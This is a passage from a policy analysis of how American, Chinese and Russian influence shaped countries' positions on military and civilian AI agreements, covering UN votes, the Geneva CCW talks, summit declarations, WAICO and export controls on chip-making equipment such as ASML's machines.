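The allies behaved differently when the subject was nuclear weapons. In 2025 Mexico introduced the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the systems governments use to command nuclear forces. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The committee approved it by 115 to 8 and the full Assembly by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time.

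The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. They can hardly all have objected to human control itself, since Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The three Western powers may have disliked a demand from states without nuclear weapons, or the link to eliminating those weapons.

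American nuclear protection covers 32 states without nuclear weapons: 29 NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea. At least 12 of the 44 abstentions therefore came from other countries. Some of the 32 may also have voted yes or missed the vote. The total is consistent with most protected allies having abstained, but does not establish that they did.

None of the 32 joined their protectors in voting against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. On the same day, 45 states voted against a resolution supporting the nuclear ban treaty, but at least 36 of them did not vote against the AI resolution. This is probably because the ban rejects nuclear deterrence altogether, while human control of nuclear weapons is compatible with it.

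An ally that abstained may have wanted to vote yes but held back to avoid embarrassing the United States, or it may equally have shared the American objections to the wording. A European ally would also have had three protectors to consider, since the United States, Britain and France all opposed the text.

### Summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which produce non-binding declarations. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024, and Spain the third, in A Coruña, in 2026. China and the United States both endorsed the first declaration. Only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third.

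The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a list published after the third summit, names 45 endorsers. They include 24 of NATO's 32 members, Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Most American allies therefore endorsed the declaration without the United States. Ukraine did too, even though it was at war and relied on American intelligence and weapons. Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China, endorsed the declaration although China did not.

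The eight NATO members missing from the list were the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states had also abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2024, when the United States was voting yes. Their caution about military AI texts is therefore older than the American reversal, so they may not have been following the United States, even though they are exposed to Russia and anxious to keep American support. Their caution may come from a wish to keep their options open against Russia, which also led them to leave the ban on anti-personnel mines.

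Neither explanation fully accounts for which allies endorsed the declaration. Finland and Norway endorsed it even though they border Russia. Japan and South Korea also endorsed it, though they depend on American protection at least as much as Slovakia does. Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia had all voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, so they had not shown the earlier reluctance that Poland had.

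A government's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it refused. It may not have sent a minister or finished consulting its defence ministry, and Spain presented the list as it stood that day, so others could join later. The best evidence of American influence would be an ally that endorsed the 2024 text, attended in 2026, raised no objection to the new draft, and then declined after the United States did. About 60 governments endorsed each of the first two declarations, so some must have dropped out by 2026. Their absence could reflect lost interest in the summits as much as deference to the two largest military powers.

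The United States had earlier announced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit in The Hague. It invited other governments to endorse a revised version that November. The declaration recommends legal reviews, thorough testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but it prohibits nothing. By the end of 2024, more than 50 governments had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but China and Russia had not.

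Allies' support for the declaration looks more like American leadership than the UN votes do, since the United States wrote the text. However, most of their armed forces already claimed to do what it called for. Its main effect may have been on the agenda. A government facing calls at home for a treaty could cite the declaration as a sign that it was acting, without accepting any ban. Allies could also endorse it and still support stricter rules elsewhere, as Belgium did.

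### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

States have come closest to binding rules on military AI in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Each of its five protocols sets rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, which is partly why supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans negotiated those treaties outside the CCW.

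In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the convention's expert group, said that a binding agreement that year was unrealistic. Russia and the United States, among others, argued that existing law was enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. In September the group agreed on a text defining the weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards possible treaty talks. A conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text.

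Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year and proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his reports give an unusually close record of the drafting.

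The conference opened on 16 November, but Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers speak, including the European Union and campaign groups. Diplomats had expected the move, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The president of the conference, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the discussion into closed informal meetings. Russia had not yet argued against a treaty at the conference, but its objection had used up part of the five days and removed much of the audience.

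A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028 early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The wording then became weaker in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, sets out almost hour by hour:

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Peru's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
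| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

On Friday night, supporters of a treaty also proposed a document with both binding and non-binding parts. The first version included a presumption that it would be a protocol, which they later dropped. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text included neither. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The delegates finished at about five in the morning,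 according to *Машинальный ответ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The change of verb may matter less than it seems, since a committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty. However, that mandate named a convention, whereas the Geneva text leaves open whether the result will be binding. Any member can reopen that question by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

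The accounts are more specific about Russia than about the United States. They agree that the United States did not want binding limits, and Løvold describes both countries as chipping away at the text. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that the United States wanted any negotiations to last five years. But the accounts record only Russia's objections in the last hours. Perhaps the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had. It may also have been content to let Russia take the blame for a result that suited both.

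### Where Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey stood

Reports disagree about what several large American allies wanted in Geneva. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, cites the Guardian in its article *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* and reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted only a politically binding document. But Head Topics reports that France sought support for a mix of legally binding and non-binding provisions.

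The drafting record gives some support to the second account of France's position, since one of the versions delegates discussed on Friday night was a mixed document. France may have proposed it as a compromise after first preferring a political text, or reporters may have described the same proposal in different ways. The claim about the other five governments is based on a single newspaper report relayed by another outlet.

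If the report is right, most of these governments were less enthusiastic in Geneva than in New York. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had voted for the 2024 resolution, and none of them voted no or abstained in 2025. Only Turkey abstained both times. The positions are compatible, because a state can support negotiations on "rules" without agreeing that the rules should be a treaty. In 2025 Britain also delivered an explanation of vote for a group of states. Governments often use these explanations to record reservations about a text.

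All six governments have their own reasons to avoid a strict treaty, so they may have agreed with the United States on this point without being pressed. Turkey exports military drones, South Korea faces a much larger army across its border, and Britain, France and Germany are spending heavily on new weapons because of the war in Ukraine. None of the reports mentions an American threat or offer.

Belgium depends on NATO much as Germany does, and both host American nuclear weapons. Yet Belgium formally proposed the treaty talks that the United States opposed, so the alliance evidently allowed members to take either position. Belgium has a smaller army and arms industry than Germany, and it has a long record of acting early against particular weapons, including the first national bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those differences seem to explain the two countries' positions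 better than anything the United States did.

### A veto and the alternatives to it

Russia had a veto in Geneva, so it did not need to persuade its allies. The four members of its military alliance that had voted for the UN resolution in 2024 could keep supporting a treaty without changing the result. The United States also had a veto. It could reject Belgium's proposal itself, so pressing Belgium to withdraw it would have annoyed an ally for no gain.

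Supporters of a treaty could also have used the veto, by refusing the weak mandate, but this would have hurt them more than their opponents. If the conference had ended without agreement, the supporters would have lost the talks, while Russia and the United States would have remained free to develop autonomous weapons. A consensus rule therefore favours states that are satisfied with the status quo, and the supporters made repeated concessions until Russia accepted.

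Blocking a treaty would be much harder in a forum that votes than it was in Geneva, where one objection was enough. If the states that voted in October 2026 split the same way, 163 in favour and 5 against, over a treaty that needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, the opponents would have to turn at least 52 supporters into opponents to defeat it. Persuading them to abstain would hardly help, since abstentions do not count towards the total.

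Some diplomats and campaigners are already considering a treaty outside the Geneva talks. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue one if the talks failed, and Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to go elsewhere. The General Assembly is an obvious candidate. Officials from 96 countries attended its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and more than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty, according to the Human Rights Watch press release *UN* (2025).

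A move toward a treaty would also give the great powers a reason to press their allies, as the United States did over the nuclear ban in 2016. Allied governments would have to decide whether they wanted rules that limited their own weapons. The 163 votes of October 2026 are therefore a poor forecast of how many states would join a treaty.

American allies would probably find such a treaty easier to join than the nuclear ban, because the American promise to defend them does not depend on autonomous weapons. That could change if the United States came to rely on these weapons to defend Taiwan's neighbours or the Baltic states. Allies would then want a clause that let them fight alongside American forces using the weapons, and those nearest to Russia or North Korea might still refuse to join so that they could keep such weapons themselves.

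If the supporters leave Geneva, Russia and the United States would probably not join the resulting treaty. Such a treaty could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and use, but it would not bind two of the states most able to build them. Staying keeps both countries in the talks until 2028, but each can veto an agreement.

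## Who has joined the civilian AI agreements, and did Washington or Beijing decide it?

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the UN General Assembly to reject a new scientific panel on AI, and only Paraguay voted with it. Nine days later the United States endorsed a declaration from an AI summit in New Delhi, as did China, Russia and many American allies.

Most agreements on civilian AI are non-binding summit declarations or UN resolutions. The main exception is a convention drawn up at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Because declarations are easy to sign, a government's refusal is usually more informative than its signature.

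### Three summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate in identifying the risks. Britain chose the guests and did not invite Russia, so the list of signatories mostly reflects whom it invited. South Korea held the next summit in May 2024. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 other countries and the EU supported. Two of those countries, Indonesia and Kenya, later joined an AI organisation that China founded.

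At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories included China, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or Britain. The American government gave no detailed reason for not signing, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes.

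| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and organisations | 91 countries and organisations |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Not invited | No | Yes |

Initially, 86 countries and two international organisations supported the New Delhi declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives the later total of 91. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea endorsed it, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

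The United States endorsed the declaration while still rejecting global governance of AI, as the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit. India's text was compatible with this position because it contained no concrete commitments and described its initiatives as voluntary. The declaration was expected on Friday but came out late on Saturday (Fortune, 2026). Governments may have spent the extra day changing the wording to win US endorsement, but the delay alone does not show that.

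### Did Britain follow the United States in Paris?

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the United States, the prime minister's spokesman said he was "not aware of the US reasons or position". An unnamed Labour MP told reporters that Britain had little strategic room to do anything else.

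Some of Britain's behaviour fits the explanation it gave. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it was not avoiding all of the summit's texts. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests its interest in national security was real.

The government also had reasons to stay close to Washington, since it wanted American investment in AI and hoped to escape President Trump's tariffs. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that the government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment and creating a business environment closer to the American one.

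Britain's later decisions give mixed evidence on whether it follows the United States. If vagueness had been reason enough to stay out in Paris, Britain should have objected to the New Delhi declaration too, but it endorsed that text when the United States did. This somewhat weakens Britain's explanation for Paris, though the New Delhi text said more about secure and robust AI, which may have met part of Britain's objection. But Britain did not follow the United States on the UN panel. It neither voted no nor abstained, and after the vote its delegate thanked the Secretary-General for the list of experts.

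So Britain does not automatically copy American positions on AI. In Paris it probably had its own doubts about the text and saw little reason to annoy Washington by signing something it thought weak. No public record shows that the United States asked Britain to refuse. Canada and Japan, which depend on American protection at least as much, both signed.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia and Mexico. China did not take part. States that did not negotiate the convention can join only by invitation, and only after it enters into force.

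The main dispute was about private companies. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover them in the same way as public bodies. The news site Euractiv reported during the talks that the United States wanted the duties to apply to the public sector only, or to let each government choose whether to extend them to companies. It reportedly had support from Britain and Canada, among others. The final text is a compromise:

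- Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf.
- For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's own rules to them or take "other appropriate measures".
- Each party must declare which of the two it will do, and may change its declaration later.

If a private bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, one party to the convention can require the bank to follow the convention's transparency rules and give rejected customers a way to complain. Another can declare that its existing consumer law is an appropriate measure. Both would formally comply, but their citizens could have different levels of protection. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and the convention doesn't cover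 national defence at all.

The United States also influenced the procedure. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the US had succeeded in moving the drafting into government-only meetings, because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Campaign groups that had been observing the talks could no longer follow changes to the text.

The evidence of influence is better here than for any of the summits, because reporters described the American aim during the talks and the final text moved towards it. The United States could get this change because European governments wanted the country with the largest AI companies in the convention. It did not get everything it asked for, since parties cannot simply ignore private companies. Some European governments may also have welcomed the flexibility, so the United States may not have had to push all of them.

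The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the convention on the first day, along with Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit ended, and Switzerland and Ukraine followed that spring. The convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council members. As of mid-2025, nobody had ratified it.

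The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump's government has shown no interest in ratifying. The Europeans may therefore have weakened the convention for a country that will not join, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol. The weaker wording could still make ratification easier for Japan and Canada.

### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on civilian AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, adopted in March with more than 120 sponsors, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help development. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July with more than 140 sponsors, focused on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. It also called for a business environment without discrimination, which China could cite against American limits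 on chip exports.

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so there is no roll call to compare. Countries did not have to choose between the two powers, and the long lists of sponsors are weak evidence of who influenced whom. The American diplomats had negotiated their text for months and presumably dropped or softened whatever would have provoked a vote.

### The vote on the scientific panel

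In August 2025, again without a vote, the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to civilian uses of AI. The panel's main job is to write a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities and risks without telling governments what to do, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

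The Secretary-General chose 40 experts for the panel, including two Americans and two Chinese, from more than 2,600 candidates. When the Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers, complained that the selection had been secretive and hurried, and ended by saying "we urge other delegations to join us in voting no", according to the UN's *General Assembly* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meeting.

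The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to a UN press release (2026). America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

Unlike the votes on military AI, this vote followed a documented American request. Seventy-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote, compared with 16 in the December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons. Some allies may have stayed away to avoid opposing the United States.

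The statements after the vote suggest that few did so for that reason, since a government trying to please Washington quietly would be unlikely to welcome the panel publicly. Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea, and Britain welcomed the experts separately. The two statements cover 31 of the 36 allies that the United States has in NATO, Asia and the Pacific. The other five are Iceland, Japan, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey, and none of them voted no or abstained. Israel, which voted with the United States against the resolutions on military AI in 2025, also joined the EU statement.

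Ukraine also joined the EU statement but abstained. It said it supported the panel but objected to a Russian member, whom it accused of close ties to Russian state institutions. Although Ukraine had good reason to avoid offending the United States, its stated objection is specific and fits its position on Russia, so the abstention is poor evidence of American influence.

Paraguay is the most likely case of a state following Washington. It is formally an American ally under the Rio Treaty, and in December 2025 it had signed an agreement on the status of American troops in the country. Its delegate did not explain the vote, which broke with the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes Paraguay. Paraguay also recognises Taiwan instead of the government in Beijing, and may distrust UN bodies in which China has influence. Argentina, which had sided with the United States on military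 AI, did not vote no this time.

The American request probably failed because the United States attached no penalty to it and was asking governments to contradict themselves. They had agreed to create the panel six months earlier, and many had put forward candidates. The American delegate promised to export American AI to countries that shared American values, but she did not make this depend on the vote. Governments that wanted American chips therefore had no particular reason to think they would lose access to them by voting for the 40 scientists.

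### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Another eight had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, puts the total at 38 later that month.

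The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

Many of them already had close ties to China. China is a major lender to Laos and Brazil's largest trading partner. Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia belong with China to the BRICS group of large developing economies. But such ties did not bring every country in. India is also in BRICS, yet none of these accounts names it as a founder. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, in February 2026.

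According to TV BRICS, a Moscow-based media network, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan also became founders. All four belong to Russia's military alliance, but the last three had broken with Russia over autonomous weapons. These three trade heavily with China and have few AI resources of their own, which is a simpler explanation for their joining than Russian pressure.

No G7 country or Western European government was a founder of WAICO, according to the Daily Sabah opinion article *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026). The published accounts also do not name any NATO member, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines or Thailand as a member, but they do not list every founder or the countries that joined later.

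Brazil, however, did join, and it is an American ally if one counts the Rio Treaty. The United States has also designated Brazil, Pakistan and Kenya "major non-NATO allies", a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons but includes no promise of defence. Venezuela signed six months after American forces seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, while the government that replaced him was under heavy American pressure on other matters. The United States either did not try to keep these countries out or did not try hard enough.

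At the time of the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter (aicentral, 2026), adds that China plans cooperation centres for regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and will provide its weather prediction system to thirty countries. The training is a modest benefit, because even if all the places went to WAICO's 38 members, each would get an average of about 26 a year. Xi also offered the places to developing countries in general, so a country may not need to join WAICO to get them, though members may still hope that China will put them first.

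Joining required little of members. Daily Sabah reports that any sovereign state can join and that the organisation has no budget mechanism or binding standards. Some members still needed approval from their parliaments. According to a 2024 UN report cited in the article, 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. A government that had not been invited to join other initiatives may have found membership in the Shanghai organisation attractive even without pressure from Beijing.

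aicentral infers that China did a lot of private lobbying, because no country announced its membership for a year and then 29 signed at once. China surely did talk to them beforehand. But countries normally sign a founding agreement together at a ceremony, so the timing does not show whether China had to press anyone.

American pressure may come later. Stanciuc reports that in August 2026 the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The draft does not show that any government has received this demand, let alone obeyed it. If the United States sends the letter, the countries that belong to both WAICO and an American-led group would provide a much better test of American pressure than WAICO's founding did.

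### Refusals, changes to the text and rival institutions

Getting other countries to join in refusing an agreement has been the least effective form of influence. In the only documented case of the United States asking others to refuse a civilian AI text, just one other country voted with it. The claim that Britain stayed out of the Paris statement to please Washington is still conjecture. Neither case shows what allies would do under a serious threat, because no such threat is on record.

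The United States did better when it negotiated. It did much to shape the Council of Europe's rules on private companies, and it wrote the first UN resolution on AI. Changing a text spares allies from choosing sides, because the American objection is resolved before they sign. It is also harder to detect than a refusal. The United States and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's convention, so a count of signatures would not show their dispute over companies.

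WAICO similarly gives China a forum whose agenda it can shape from the start. But it does not yet have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because countries outside it have lost nothing. Its members can still use American chips, attend the UN's dialogue and endorse declarations like the one in New Delhi. Membership would become a real choice between the two powers only if China reserved something valuable for members or the United States took something away from them.

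## Do chips, market access and trade deals give new means of pressure?

Long before AI, the United States used its allies' dependence on it to limit what they sold to a rival. From 1950, Western governments met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and its decisions had to be unanimous, so the United States could not outvote a reluctant ally. But its allies needed its aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 required the president to end military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let embargoed goods reach the bloc. Unless the goods were arms or nuclear materials, he could continue the aid if ending it would harm American security.

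The allies largely accepted the embargo on arms but resisted a broad ban on industrial goods, because they had traded more with eastern Europe than the United States had. In 1952 Denmark delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union despite American objections, and President Truman continued aid to Denmark. In 1954 CoCom's members shortened the embargo list, largely at Britain's urging. In 1957 Britain stopped applying CoCom's stricter list for China, and other members followed. Governments could request exceptions for individual sales, and in the 1970s the United States became one of the leading applicants for them.

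The threat to cut aid was large but hard to carry out, because a cut would have weakened the armies that the United States was funding to help defend Europe. Still, the allies kept a common list until 1994, long after most of them had stopped receiving aid, so many of them probably shared the list's basic aim.

A dispute in 1982 showed the limits of a different method, extending American sanctions to allies' companies. President Reagan applied the sanctions to European companies that were using American designs to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies' contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The allies objected above all to the claim that American law could govern their companies at home, which is also the main Dutch objection to American chip policy today.

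### The machines that make chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The restrictions would have achieved less if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the American suppliers, so the United States asked their governments to adopt similar controls. Both governments agreed in January 2023 but did not publish the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, without naming China as the target.

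The Dutch controls mainly affect ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had already kept these machines from Chinese buyers. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced models, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. The next month the United States unilaterally restricted two further models because they contained American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and copied the relevant American wording into its own rules. It regained formal control over licensing by adopting most of the policy the United States wanted. The trade minister said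 she was acting for Dutch security, and that may also have been a reason.

Another American legal tool, the foreign direct product rule, can require an American licence for a product that a foreign company makes abroad if American technology or software went into the product or the factory. For example, the rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling a Chinese company chips made on American machines. When the United States applied the rule to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. An ally facing this rule has to choose between its own restrictions and American ones, as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

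The arrangement was under strain in late 2026. A bipartisan American bill, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions itself. These would also cover repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories. The bill's sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and in November the Dutch foreign minister said his government was working to stop the MATCH Act.

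The Dutch government has more to lose than in 2023. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch trade minister also complained that the United States still sells some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. If the bill passes, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask the United States not to enforce the law, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in Chinese state media that cites Reuters.

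IO+ reports that two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore achieve little at first, but without maintenance the factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

These controls are the best evidence that the United States can get allies to join an arrangement affecting AI. But they cover machines sold by a few companies, which the United States could restrict directly. It has no similar way to replace an ally's signature on a treaty. It could still threaten to restrict ASML unless the Netherlands signed or rejected an AI agreement, but there is no public record of it doing so.

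### Access to chips and models

A great power that controls the supply of AI chips can set different conditions for each country. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that capped how much American AI computing power many countries could import, while exempting close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. It later planned to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, according to Business Standard's *White House to launch plan to boost US AI globally* (2025). Under either policy, officials could make a licence or package depend on a country's diplomatic choices.

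Access to models can stop faster than access to chips, because a company can close an account in minutes but cannot easily recover hardware it has already delivered. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to two models for non-US nationals. The order lasted about eighteen days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. It treated allies and rivals alike, so it was a poor way to influence any particular government.

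The order may also have helped Chinese competitors. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of use by American firms rose from about 11 per cent before February to more than 30 per cent. The order was at most one cause, because the comparison starts months before it and Chinese models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper. But one American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to a Chinese model during the suspension. Each interruption gives customers a reason to keep a second supplier, which makes the next threat less effective.

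### Tariffs over digital rules

The United States has used trade pressure against other countries' digital policies with some success. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada said two days later that it would drop the tax, and the timing makes American influence very likely. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. He did not name any AI treaty, but governments could reasonably expect him to treat strict AI rules the same way.

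Tariff threats work well against a single exporter that depends heavily on the American market, but tariffs also raise prices for American buyers and invite retaliation. A large economy can absorb the cost more easily than a small one, and the European Union kept its main digital laws after the August tariff threat.

### What the Malaysian and Cambodian clauses require

In October 2025 the United States signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that deal explicitly with third countries. The Malaysian text has four relevant provisions:

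- If Malaysia makes a new free trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests", the United States may end its own agreement and restore its earlier tariff, provided that consultations have failed.
- Malaysia must consult the United States before making a new digital trade agreement with such a country.
- If the United States restricts imports from a third country for reasons of economic or national security, Malaysia must, after consultation, adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable, where the two share the concern.
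- Malaysia must cooperate on export controls and keep its companies from supplying what the American controls block.

The Cambodian agreement gives the United States a similar right to terminate. Neither agreement defines American interests precisely, so the United States has considerable freedom to decide when a partner's actions justify termination.

None of this forbids Malaysia from joining an AI treaty or WAICO, China's AI organisation. The termination clause covers trade agreements, and the digital clause requires only consultation. An AI agreement could fall under these clauses if it included trade preferences or rules on data flows. The clause on export controls could matter more, because a country that has promised to follow American chip controls might be unable to accept an agreement that guarantees open trade in chips.

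The clauses soon lost much of their force. The Malaysian agreement let the United States restore a tariff based on an emergency law, but on 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise such tariffs. The United States then charged all its trading partners the same 10 per cent tariff, so countries with agreements lost their advantage, according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*. In March Malaysia's trade minister called the agreement "null and void".

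Malaysia kept open the option of ratifying the agreement, however. It had received no formal notice from the United States and was waiting for the next American move, according to Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). In July the same minister said that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The agreement's absence did little visible harm, since trade with the United States had grown by 10.1 per cent in the first four months of the year.

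The United States still had other ways to raise tariffs. It warned governments not to abandon their agreements and opened investigations into industrial policy in Malaysia, Cambodia and other economies, according to Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026). The investigations gave Malaysia a reason to keep negotiating, but they also made its agreement with the United States less attractive, because the agreement had not protected it from new trade pressure.

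### China's minerals, loans and open models

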